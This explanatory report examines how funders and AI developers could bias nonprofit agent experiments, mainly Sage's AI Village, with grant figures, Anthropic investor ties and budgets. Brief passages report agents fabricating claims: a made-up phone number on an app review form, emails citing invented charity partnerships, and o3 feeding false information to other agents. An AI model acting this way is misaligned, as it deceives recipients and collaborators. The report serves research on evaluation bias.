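# How grants and model access shape nonprofit experiments with AI agents

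## What nonprofit agent experiments are and what they depend on

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as a computer, over many steps towards a goal. Since 2025, several groups have let agents run for days, weeks or months on loosely defined tasks and published the results. Some are AI companies trying out their own models, and others are nonprofits. The best-known nonprofit experiment is the AI Village, a public project in which agents from competing companies share a group chat and pursue goals on their own computers. Sage, a US charity whose stated mission is to "build tools to make sense of the future", has run the Village since April 2025 through AI Digest, its project explaining AI trends to policymakers and the public.

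A nonprofit agent experiment has no paying customers, and the people who run it do not train the models they study. They need funders, which are foundations, pooled funds or individuals who give money without buying a service. They also need developers, the companies that train and sell AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Funders and developers may each have a stake in how the results look.

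### Open-ended experiments and scored benchmarks

The usual way to measure an AI model is a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks, often hundreds of them, which software grades automatically and reduces to a score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a looser kind of test and place the AI Village in it. They ask five things of an evaluation:

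- Does it take place among live users and services, or in a sealed test environment?
- Would the task take a person days or weeks?
- Are there few enough tasks for someone to study each one closely?
- May humans step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test?
- Does the result rest mainly on reading the agent's logs, or on a single number?

No one answer settles the matter, and the authors look at the overall pattern. (One of the eighteen, Shoshannah Tekofsky, works at AI Digest, so the paper is not a fully outside view of the Village.)

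They argue against relying on benchmarks alone because scores can be too high or too low. Any task precise enough to grade is also precise enough to train for, which can inflate scores, and an agent that could do the work may fail on a CAPTCHA or a badly built web form. In their own trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and it succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. A pass/fail grade would have recorded only that result, but the logs showed that the agent had also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, although it had asked for help earlier in the same run when it could not find some credentials.

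Open-ended tests provide this detail but have weaknesses. Experimenters run them only a few times, so luck in a single run can outweigh any real difference between two models, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests "cannot cleanly rank models". Nobody can repeat a run exactly. Often, only the people who ran the experiment write it up, which matters most to anyone worried about bias.

### How the AI Village works

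In *How the AI Village works* (June 2026), Adam Binksmith describes the project's design. Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, a Google account with email, and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Software called a scaffold turns a model into an agent by supplying prompts, memory and tools.

The scaffold works in a loop. Sage's server sends the model a prompt with basic information about its situation and tools, a reminder of the current goal, the agent's memory, and the latest events: chat messages, the agent's own recent actions and its reasoning for them. The model replies in a set format, choosing one action, such as typing text, clicking at given coordinates or posting to the chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt.

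A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to clear space. Every 40 actions, it prompts the agent to write down what it should keep, adds that note to the end of the agent's memory, and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent must condense it. Agents can also ask a search tool about past events, and another AI model answers after reading the chat transcript for the relevant dates.

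This memory carries over from goal to goal, which makes it harder to say what a given model is like. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that repeated summarizing tends to keep an agent's conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them. For example, the AI Village team's own review of 2025 describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its memory with reports of interface errors, many of which were its own misclicks, and then treated the next misclick as another bug. The Village runs one copy of each model, with one memory, so it is unknown whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same, as the reviewers acknowledge.

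The scaffold is nearly the same for every agent. Gemini agents get a few extra instructions to prevent mistakes they kept making, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that cannot process images, works only through text commands. To check whether the scaffold was holding agents back, Sage ran a second copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison was informal and covered only one model, so it doesn't show whether the common scaffold suits other developers' models equally well.

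#### Goals and human control

Staff set a goal by posting a message in the chat. In 2025 goals lasted one to four weeks; by mid-2026 staff usually set a new one each Monday. Agents have raised money for charity, competed to sell merchandise, played chess, built a tool to help people find poverty benefits, and given each other "therapy" for recurring faults. In some weeks the agents choose their own goals.

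After the opening message, staff mostly leave the agents alone. Binksmith says they usually send one to four steering messages a week, during which the agents run for 20 hours. Staff step in when the software breaks, when an agent is confused for an understandable reason, and sometimes when agents drift far from the goal, though they often let the drift continue to see where it leads. Kapoor and colleagues class the human role in the Village as "setup-only". That is a little too strong given these messages, and it was certainly too strong for the first months, when any viewer could write in the group chat. Viewers helped the agents, distracted them and occasionally trolled them, until Sage closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025.

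The strictest human control is on contact with outsiders. Before an agent writes to a real person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the text and recipient to Sage, whose staff approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI agents elsewhere. According to Binksmith, refusals are enforced by a prompt telling the agent not to go ahead.

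Sage adopted the rule after agents sent false or unwanted emails. While working on two goals in late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as claims about partnerships with charities. Only dozens reached anyone, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. Later, when staff asked for "acts of kindness" over the holidays, the agents sent thank-you emails that some recipients regarded as spam.

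#### Growth since April 2025

The Village began with four agents whose only task was to raise as much money as possible for charity, as Binksmith announced that month in *Introducing the AI Village*. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and they raised $1,984 in 38 days, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*. The figures below come from the 2025 review, AI Digest's timeline, Binksmith's June 2026 account and Kozobarich.

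| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 (from mid-July) |
| October to December 2025 | 10, then 11 | 4 (from late October) |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 |

The AI Village had moved to eight hours a day by July 2026, when its newsletter carried an updated description. The number of agents multiplied by their daily hours rose from 8 agent-hours at the start to 216 in August 2026, a 27-fold increase in sixteen months. Sage has also opened a smaller side Village of 11 agents that people can join.

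The number of running models has grown mostly because Sage's policy is to add each new frontier model from a leading developer and seldom remove an old one. Staff usually split the models between two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind plus the best open-source model, and another for the rest.

The results are hard to classify. Kozobarich calls the Village "closer to a field site" than to a controlled experiment. The 2025 review presents events in the Village as existence proofs, which show that an agent can do a certain thing but not how often it would.

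### Two larger nonprofits

This report also discusses two organizations bigger than Sage, because they have published more about their arrangements with funders and developers. METR is a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does use their models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens". It has a published conflict-of-interest policy.

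Epoch AI runs benchmarks and tracks trends in AI, such as the growth of computing power. Its *For press* page describes it as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit", and its *Funders* page lists the larger donations it has received, with dates and amounts. Its *Work with our experts* page says it developed the mathematics test FrontierMath, one of its best-known benchmarks, in collaboration with OpenAI.

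Unlike the Village, METR and Epoch AI mostly measure defined abilities or collect data, and METR also assesses risks in cooperation with developers. Neither is known for running a standing group of agents from rival companies and reporting on how the agents behave. Evidence about how METR or Epoch AI handles a developer therefore suggests what can happen at Sage but doesn't prove that it does.

### Money and models

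The table above shows the Village's dependence on funders. The 2025 review attributes the increase from two to four hours a day to "increased funding", and running more agents for longer costs more still. If a funder withdrew, the Village could shrink or end, though Sage could, at least in principle, look for another funder.

It has no such option with a developer. Each step of the loop sends a request to a developer's model, normally through an API, the paid interface that lets outside software use the model. Only Google can supply Gemini for an experiment on how Gemini behaves. When a developer shuts a model down, its agent has to leave the Village. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters and keep running them without the developer's continuing permission.

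As well as ordinary paid access, developers may offer credits, which are free or discounted API use, or access to a model before its public release. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators pre-release access and legal protection for safety tests that might otherwise break the terms of service. Such help would improve experiments, but it would also increase the support that developers could withdraw.

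### Selection bias and description bias

A funder or developer with influence over an experiment could distort it in two ways. Selection bias, as used here, affects which models, tasks or incidents the experimenters study or report. For example, they might leave out a sponsor's weakest model. Description bias affects how they word, explain or grade the same behavior, depending on whose model showed it or who is paying. For example, they might write that one company's agent "got confused" and a rival's agent "lied" when both had made the same false statement on the same evidence. Either bias can occur without the other. Experimenters may include models from every major developer but describe one developer's models more leniently.

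An open-ended experiment offers more room for both than a benchmark does. A benchmark's designers also make many choices, but mostly in advance, and the grading software then applies one rule to every model. Sage's staff keep making choices while the experiment runs. They pick the next goal, decide whether to correct an agent that has strayed from it, retire agents that disrupt the others, and select a few episodes to write up from an enormous record.

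A 2025 exchange about the Village touched on both kinds of tilt, in the selection of goals and in the description of results. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and a donor to the project, had argued for funding it in *My pitch for the AI Village*, where he called it a "qualitative benchmark". In the comments, a reader supported the funding but asked Sage for "less cute goals and frames" and more attention to the agents' darker tendencies, such as cheating. Sage replied that it had already reported some cheating, but that the agents had mostly been cooperative and clumsy, "so that's what we've reported". The reader answered that raising money for charity is an unusually prosocial goal, and that agents told to make as much money as possible might behave less well. Sage had considered giving the agents that goal first, but put it aside because they had no bank accounts.

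The reader's point was reasonable, because the choice of goal can limit which behaviors appear. But Sage gave a practical reason for its choice, and nothing in the exchange suggests that a funder or developer influenced it.

### Why a dependence is not yet a bias

A conflict of interest is a stake, usually financial, that could sway someone's judgment, whether or not it does. It leads to bias in published work only if the experimenters acted differently because of the stake and that difference affected what they published. A grant record or an offer of credits shows only that the stake existed.

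The remaining steps are hard to establish because ordinary causes can produce the same evidence. Sage removed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it could not use the Village's tools, according to the 2025 review, though someone looking for favoritism might count the removal against Sage. Sage also removed OpenAI's o3 after it had repeatedly passed false information to the other agents for months. The same review reports that Claude agents "led on nearly every goal", which could reflect favoritism toward Anthropic or Claude models being better at using computers in 2025. But it also disclosed the Claude agents' invented charity partnerships. Telling favoritism from fair reporting would require knowing how Sage treats comparable behavior in models from developers to which it owes more and those to which it owes less.

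A record that looks even-handed can still be biased, because omissions are hard to notice. Binksmith acknowledges that staff can publicize only a fraction of the agents' activity and don't look into a great deal of it themselves. In June 2026 Sage opened more than a year of agent transcripts to researchers, so outsiders can now compare its descriptions with the logs and look for incidents it left out. The logs will be less useful for judging Sage's choice of models and goals, because they cover only the models that took part and the goals that Sage set.

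## Who pays, and which payers have money in AI companies

Sage gets almost all its income from donations. In 2024 it received about $1.2 million from donors, $5,400 for services and $4,608 in interest, according to its tax return, as republished by the charity-filings website Siviq. Most of the donations came from one grantmaker, and the couple behind it were early investors in Anthropic. METR and Epoch AI have far larger incomes and have also received contributions from early Anthropic investors.

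### Sage's income

Sage named its main funders in its 2025 request for donations, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, on Manifund, a website where projects post public funding requests. Manifund gives each of its "regrantors" a budget, and they decide for themselves which requests to support.

Sage reported that in 2024 Open Philanthropy gave it $550,000 for AI Digest and another $550,000 for its forecasting tools. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, his wife, Cari Tuna, and Holden Karnofsky. In its grant notice, Open Philanthropy said the AI Digest money was for public explainers and demos about AI capabilities. The Village did not exist yet. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, also gave Sage $10,000 but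 nothing in its main round that year.

Sage's 2024 tax return indicates that donors gave about $119,000 more than Sage listed on Manifund. The return shows $1,496,441 in contributions, but whoever prepared it seems to have counted Sage's existing bank balance as a new contribution. Sage ended 2023 with $267,616, according to the previous year's return on Siviq, yet the 2024 return has an opening balance of zero and a tick in the box for a charity's first return. Subtracting the old balance leaves $1,228,825 in contributions. Adding the $5,400 of service income gives exactly the total listed as public support in another part of the return. The donors' names are withheld from the public copy.

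Sage's income is also uneven. It took in about $722,000 in 2022 and no gifts in 2023, when it ran on savings. At the end of May 2025 it had enough money to last until about February 2026, and it told donors it wanted to always have at least a year's worth. A late or refused renewal could have left it short of money within months.

#### The 2025 budgets

Sage offered donors three budgets for AI Digest, including the Village, for the year from May 2025.

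| Scenario | Budget | Full-time-equivalent staff | Cost of running models | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8 million | 2.75 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Growth | $1.5 million | 4.75 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3 million | 6.75 | $90,000 | $100,000 |

Most of the extra money was for hiring. Running the models took only 4% to 6% of each budget, but the Village was then active for only a few hours each weekday. Running it around the clock would have cost about $500,000 more a year, ten times the model budget under Continuation. Sage said research credits from developers could cover this, and invited readers to help with an endorsement or an introduction. Credits on that scale would have made a developer Sage's second-largest supporter, after Open Philanthropy.

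#### Gifts in 2025

By June 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Sage another $20,000, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on new technologies, expected to give $100,000 for the Village. The staff member handling Sage's application at Open Philanthropy was sympathetic to funding the Continuation budget, or $100,000 to $200,000 less. Sage said it would "strongly prefer" the Growth budget.

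Several individuals also gave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who advises Sage on the Village, announced a $100,000 donation. Joel Becker directed $71,700 to Sage from a Manifund regranting budget. Erik Jenner gave $25,000, Thomas Larsen gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda and Manifund's Austin Chen gave smaller sums.

For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round later that year, the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $170,000 for Sage, including the earlier $20,000. Twelve evaluators worked on the round in three groups. Each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn, the only funder, decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The three evaluators in the "Freedom Track" group recommended all of Sage's money, and the other two groups recommended none.

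Less public information is available for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce the results of another round, again with Tallinn's money, in the fall. Sage signed its 2024 tax return in November 2025, so its 2025 return may appear around the end of 2026. That return should show the total for 2025, but probably not the donors' names.

### How much comes from one funder

Open Philanthropy supplied $1.1 million, or 99%, of the $1.11 million that Sage listed for 2024. Based on the tax return, its share would be closer to 90% if both grants arrived within the calendar year and the unlisted $119,000 came from other donors.

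The 2025 figure can only be an estimate, because Sage last updated its Manifund page before Open Philanthropy had decided. The table below uses the range that Open Philanthropy's staff member indicated.

| Source | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $600,000 to $800,000 | Indication to Sage, June 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $170,000 | Published recommendation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | $100,000 | Donor's comment |
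| Foresight Institute | $100,000 | Sage's expectation |
| Joel Becker | $71,700 | Donor's comments |
| Erik Jenner | $25,000 | Donor's comment |
| Thomas Larsen | $10,000 | Donor's comment |
| **Total** | **$1,076,700 to $1,276,700** | |

On these figures, Open Philanthropy's share was between 56% and 63%, assuming that all the other money arrived in 2025 and that Sage had no other large donor. The share would be higher if Open Philanthropy gave more than it had indicated. It would have been 76% if Open Philanthropy had paid for the whole Growth budget, or between 71% and 74% if it had renewed the $550,000 for forecasting on top of the range in the table. Sage's largest funder therefore seems to have provided between just over half and about three-quarters of its money in 2025, well down from the year before.

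Sage still depended considerably on Open Philanthropy. The other gifts in the table add up to $476,700, enough for about seven months of the Continuation budget. Without Open Philanthropy, Sage would have had to shrink or find another funder fairly quickly.

The Village may have depended less on Open Philanthropy than Sage as a whole did. Foresight's money was for the Village, and Becker asked Sage to use at least his first donation for it too, though he did not legally restrict the money. But the staff who run the Village also work on the rest of AI Digest, so the general funding can't be divided precisely between the two. Becker argued on Manifund that the Village was one of the most interesting scientific projects in AI. He thought traditional funders were "far too unambitious" about it, and guessed that other grantmakers undervalued it because they saw AI Digest mainly as a communications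 project.

Two of the smaller funders, the Foresight Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also not entirely separate sources. In the 2025 round, Tallinn funded $175,000 in general support for Foresight as well as the $170,000 for Sage, though Foresight may have paid for its Village grant from other income.

### METR and Epoch AI

In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, the conference organization. That is about fourteen times what Sage received from all its donors in 2024. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the money was part of about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The Audacious Project's members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, but METR did not specify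 which members paid for Canary.

In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million more in six months. These were commitments, which donors may pay over several years.

METR thanks supporters including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but says there are "many others". The list gives no amounts, so readers can't use it to calculate the largest funder's share. METR's ban on company money also covers donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR also received $548,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, but $428,000 of that was a matching pledge, payable only if other donors gave too. The fund introduced such pledges partly to make its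 grantees less dependent on it. Sage's grant had no matching condition.

Epoch AI's position is closer to Sage's in 2024, though the sums are much larger. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total $47.8 million, including $22,732,096 in October 2026. The other entries with amounts total $2.2 million. Coefficient Giving therefore gave about 96% of the listed money. That figure excludes smaller donations, a Schmidt Sciences grant listed without an amount, and Epoch AI's contract income.

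Some of those contracts are with developers whose models Epoch AI tests. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and built FrontierMath for OpenAI, an arrangement that later led to a dispute about disclosure. In 2026 it audited FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and assessed Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on the same benchmark. Epoch AI does not publish its fees. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidize its partners, and that any profit goes mainly to its public research. Before taking on work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

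Epoch AI also invests part of its savings in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, but doesn't name the companies. It reasons that these investments will pay off most if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This may be sensible financial planning, but it means that Epoch, like its donors, has a stake in the industry it measures. Sage's balance sheet showed only cash at the end of 2024.

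### Who owns a stake in a developer

#### The early Anthropic investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, a few months after its founders left OpenAI. According to MergerLinks (2021), Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Sage's two largest institutional funders therefore both get their money from early Anthropic investors. Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, has supported METR and Epoch AI.

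*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reposts much of a New York Times article about Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them on the stock market. The shares would now be worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

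When Open Philanthropy made its 2024 grants, the couple still owned the shares themselves. The Village opened in April 2025, so probably all of its results have appeared since the couple transferred the shares and gave up any personal gain. They may still have a say in how the nonprofit spends the proceeds, however, and because the nonprofit is unnamed, there is no way to tell whether those proceeds will reach Coefficient Giving or its grantees. Moskovitz's fortune also came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, develops AI models.

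Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic are personal as well as financial. Its co-founder, Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had gone to work for Anthropic by February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. None of this shows that Karnofsky had anything to do with Sage's grants.

Less is known about what happened to Tallinn's stake. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists Tallinn as an investor in both the 2021 round and a $580 million round in April 2022, but gives no information about whether Tallinn later sold or gave away any of the shares. Tallinn funded all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant round, so this is the largest gap in what is known about the stakes of Sage's funders.

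METR's connection to Anthropic through Jane Street is weaker. Caproasia lists Jane Street as an Anthropic investor, but METR thanks individuals from the firm, not the firm itself. These individuals may benefit when their employer's investments do well, though probably only a little from any one investment.

#### Individual donors and directors

Sage mentions on its Manifund page that Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, but it is unclear from the page whether he kept any OpenAI shares. Nanda is a researcher at Google DeepMind, but described the gift as a token one, and it came from a regranting budget. The page lists no employer for most of the other individual donors.

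Among the donors, Becker mentioned being friends with Eli Lifland and Misha Yagudin, two of Sage's founders, and Larsen declared no conflicts of interest. Donors may not think to disclose shareholdings even when they disclose friendships, and comments on Manifund seldom mention whether a donor has any.

Sage's board has at least one link to an AI developer. Its three directors in 2024 were Lifland, Yagudin and Aaron Ho, and by June 2025 Ho was working as an engineer at Meta. On its 2023 tax return, Sage said it required officers to declare conflicts of interest every year and stay out of decisions that involve them. On the 2024 return, it answered "no" when asked whether it had a conflict-of-interest policy. That answer could be a clerical mistake, like the tick in the box for a first return.

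#### Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation

Much more money tied to AI developers may soon be available. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

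Most of this money is promised but not yet available to charities. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders' pledge doesn't commit them to AI safety, and nonprofits in global health and animal welfare are also hoping for a share. But even a tiny fraction would transform a group of Sage's size. One ten-thousandth of the founders' pledge is $11.2 million, enough to cover the Continuation budget for fourteen years.

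The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, has also begun to make grants, and the safety of AI models is one of its interests. Its wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's value. Sage, METR and Epoch AI do not name the foundation or any of Anthropic's founders among their funders.

### How a funder could profit from a flattering report

If Sage described Claude agents too favorably, an Anthropic shareholder would profit only if customers, investors or officials read the description, believed it, and acted on it in a way that raised Anthropic's revenue or share price. For the shareholding to have caused the bias, the shareholder would also have to fund Sage, and Sage's staff would have to know or guess what the shareholder wanted and hope for another grant.

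A large shareholder in an AI company could recover much of the cost of a grant from a rise in the share price too small for anyone to notice. On a holding of $3 billion, a 0.01% rise is worth $300,000, more than half of AI Digest's 2024 grant.

The story is implausible because a report on the Village would be unlikely to move the price at all. In June 2025 AI Digest had about 15,000 mailing list subscribers and 3,800 Twitter followers. Until November 2026 Anthropic had no public share price, and investors agreed on its value in occasional private rounds after looking at its business. Caproasia put the valuation at $965 billion in May 2026, so it rose by more than half in the six months before the company went public. The effect of a few posts about agents selling merchandise would be impossible to detect among changes of that size. The public listing does make it faster to profit from a report,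 since investors can now trade on news about Claude the day it appears.

Sage's reports could more plausibly affect a shareholder's investment by influencing policy. Sage hopes to influence government decisions, and told donors that a senior White House adviser on AI followed its Twitter account. Its reports could help delay regulation if they make agents look harmless, or hasten it if they make agents look dangerous, and either would affect every developer. An Anthropic shareholder might therefore want all agents to look good, as well as wanting Claude to look better than its rivals. Comparing how Sage writes about different developers' models could reveal favoritism toward Claude, but not leniency toward all of them.

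Moskovitz, at least, has publicly taken a position that runs against that kind of financial interest. He told the Times that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which would probably make the shares less valuable if they did. The grant terms also offer some protection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Sage general support, and Open Philanthropy's notice described a broad purpose without mentioning any developer. Neither document gives the funder a say over what Sage writes about a particular model, although staff who want a grant renewed may still be influenced by what they think the funder would like to read.

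Donating the shares removes the donor's personal gain but can give more organizations a financial interest in Anthropic. If the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake funds AI safety work, every organization that hopes for its grants will be slightly better off when Anthropic's shares rise in value. The founders' pledge would have the same effect on a much larger scale. A nonprofit could then have a financial interest in Anthropic's success even if it took no money from the company and none of its funders stood to profit personally.

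## How funders' views about AI risk could reach the experiment

Sage's main funders all say that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and they give partly to prevent one. That belief could affect the Village even if none of them owned a share in an AI company. It could influence which projects get money, which questions researchers study, whose advice Sage hears, what Sage thinks will help it win the next grant, and which readers it tries to reach. The clearest case is Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped come up with the idea for the Village and then gave it money. Nothing public suggests that any funder has asked Sage for alarming results.

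### What the funders believe

According to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, there is a "strong possibility" that AI systems will soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains. Coefficient Giving thinks this could bring great prosperity, or a global catastrophe through misuse, accidents or loss of control. It has made more than 570 grants in this area, for technical safety research, policy work, training, and projects that would matter most if such systems arrive soon. George Rosenfeld, its deputy director for catastrophic risks, expresses similar views in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026), where he explains to friends and family why he finds AI's current course worrying. Coefficient Giving's newsletter republished the letter.

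The Survival and Flourishing Fund aims to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. In the fund's 2026 call for applications, the organizers warned that AI could replace the human species entirely if humanity isn't careful. They also worry about governments or companies using AI to concentrate power. The fund's funder, Jaan Tallinn, favors legal and technical limits on AI, such as liability laws and off-switches.

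The Foresight Institute shares both fears but is more enthusiastic about the technology. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns of "civilization-destroying capabilities" and of computing power and talent becoming concentrated in a few hands. In response, it proposes a decentralized network of researchers who use AI to speed up science and make AI safer. The institute gives about $5 million a year in AI grants, and one of its four categories is "safe multi-agent scenarios", which covers preventing collusion and helping groups coordinate. That category is close to what the Village studies.

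Kokotajlo wants to end the "crazy arms race to superintelligence". In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he wrote that his main remaining hope was for people outside the AI companies to notice how little anyone understands these systems. He also thinks AIs probably deserve moral consideration and rights, and that people should look for ways to cooperate with AIs whose values differ from their own instead of just deleting them.

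The funders therefore agree more about the danger than about how to respond to it, and no single result would please them all. A report that agents organized themselves smoothly could encourage a funder who wants AI to accelerate science and alarm one who wants to slow AI down.

### The donor who proposed the Village

Kokotajlo suggested the idea to Sage in August 2024, eight months before the Village opened. He disclosed this in a footnote to his pitch and said it made him "a bit biased". A donor's beliefs about AI therefore helped bring the experiment about, but this doesn't show whether those beliefs affected anything Sage later reported.

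He gave two main reasons for funding the Village. Scientists would learn things that benchmarks miss, because nobody breaks the problems down for the agents and the agents can recruit humans to help. It would also show the public AI's progress vividly, much as a row of pictures from successive image generators shows more than a table of scores. He guessed that people and foundations concerned with AI safety should spend $4 million a year on it, out of about $100 million in total.

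Several readers who shared his concern about AI disagreed. One argued in the comments that tests of AI capabilities probably do more harm than good unless their makers keep them away from AI companies, because researchers can use them as targets. That reader also expected a successful Village to inspire imitators who cared less about safety. Another reader cited ImageNet, the image-recognition test that helped set off the modern AI boom.

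Kokotajlo agreed that helping capabilities researchers was his main worry, but said the same objection applies to METR, whose work he values. He asked whether he should be trying to suppress information about how fast AI is improving. The first reader replied that the problem was giving companies something they could easily repeat and improve on, rather than information as such. The reader was unsure how far this applied to the Village as it stood. It probably applies less to the Village than to most tests, since nobody can rerun a week there exactly and there is no overall score to raise.

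Others objected that the Village would add to AI hype. Kokotajlo had written that AI companies already had plenty of hype, so a little more would hardly matter. One commenter took this as a sign of poor focus and thought the money should go directly to alignment research, warnings about extinction, or campaigns for a pause in AI development. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, though he admitted he might have "made a big mistake".

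This argument matters to the question of bias because it shows that fearing AI did not automatically make people want the Village funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators were also divided. Only those in the Freedom Track, who consider how to stop AI from concentrating power, recommended money for Sage. Two of these three evaluators, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed to be named. But evaluators in that round often supported projects outside their own track, so the grant doesn't show that the Freedom Track evaluators saw the Village as a defense of freedom.

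#### Science or communications

Supporters also disagreed about what they were paying for. Joel Becker thought other funders were wrong to treat the Village as a communications project, but he also saw weaknesses in it as science. He wrote on Manifund that it was unclear what anyone should learn from it, because he did not know how far to trust the setup, including whether Sage was getting the best out of the models, and because "the effective sample size is tiny". He still gave more money, arguing that AI systems were close to solving every difficult technical benchmark and yet could not carry out basic experiments.

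Erik Jenner, another donor, hoped to learn about the personalities of different models by watching them pursue the same goal in the same environment. He thought people who followed the Village closely had probably already gained much intuitive knowledge about this, but that the hard part would be turning it into something others could use.

Becker's distinction affects how much a funder's views could influence the Village. If the Village is a scientific project, a supporter can ask for more runs and better controls, and an inconclusive result still counts as a finding. A communications project needs a memorable story, and a shared belief about what matters in AI could easily influence the choice of story without anyone noticing.

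### The questions in calls for proposals

Funders can also influence research by announcing what they want to pay for. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform important real-world tasks, and it later funded $25 million worth of them. It worried that existing tests could leave the opinions of both optimists and skeptics about AI progress unchanged. It wanted high scores on the new benchmarks to make skeptics take the risks more seriously, and low scores to make worried experts less worried, at least for now.

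The call also required applicants to build a set of tasks and report how at least one agent performed on them. They could not propose tests of a model's values, ethics or alignment, or of whether it refuses harmful requests. The call therefore focused on what agents could do and left out most of what they were inclined to do, which is much of what makes the Village interesting.

In a second call in early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, concentrated on catastrophic risks. It was especially interested in four groups of abilities:

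- carrying out AI research and development;
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar, hostile environments;
- undermining human oversight, for example through scheming or persuasion;
- attacking computer systems.

In the second call, the funder wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong enough performance would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. This was reasonable, because many tests are too easy or too narrow for a high score to prove much, and a model that fails one may do better with different tools or prompts. But this preference made the second call less even-handed than the first. Researchers who designed a hard test and found nothing dangerous would have given the funder less of what it wanted, even if their work was just as good.

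Probably very little of this reached the Village through the calls themselves. Open Philanthropy's notice of the AI Digest grant mentions neither of its calls for benchmarks, and the Village would have been an odd candidate for either, since it has no fixed set of tasks. At the same time as the 2023 call, Open Philanthropy announced another for projects on the real-world effects of language models, according to the webinar slides *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. AI Digest's explainers would fit that description, but the grant notice doesn't link them to that call.

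Sage told donors that it focuses on the capabilities it expects to matter most, and gave agency, deception, and the ability to speed up AI research as examples. All three are close to the concerns of the 2025 call. But Sage's founders and advisers had been thinking about these subjects for years, so they may have reached the same list independently. The goals Sage set the agents in 2025, such as selling merchandise and playing chess, also look nothing like tests of cyberattacks or scheming.

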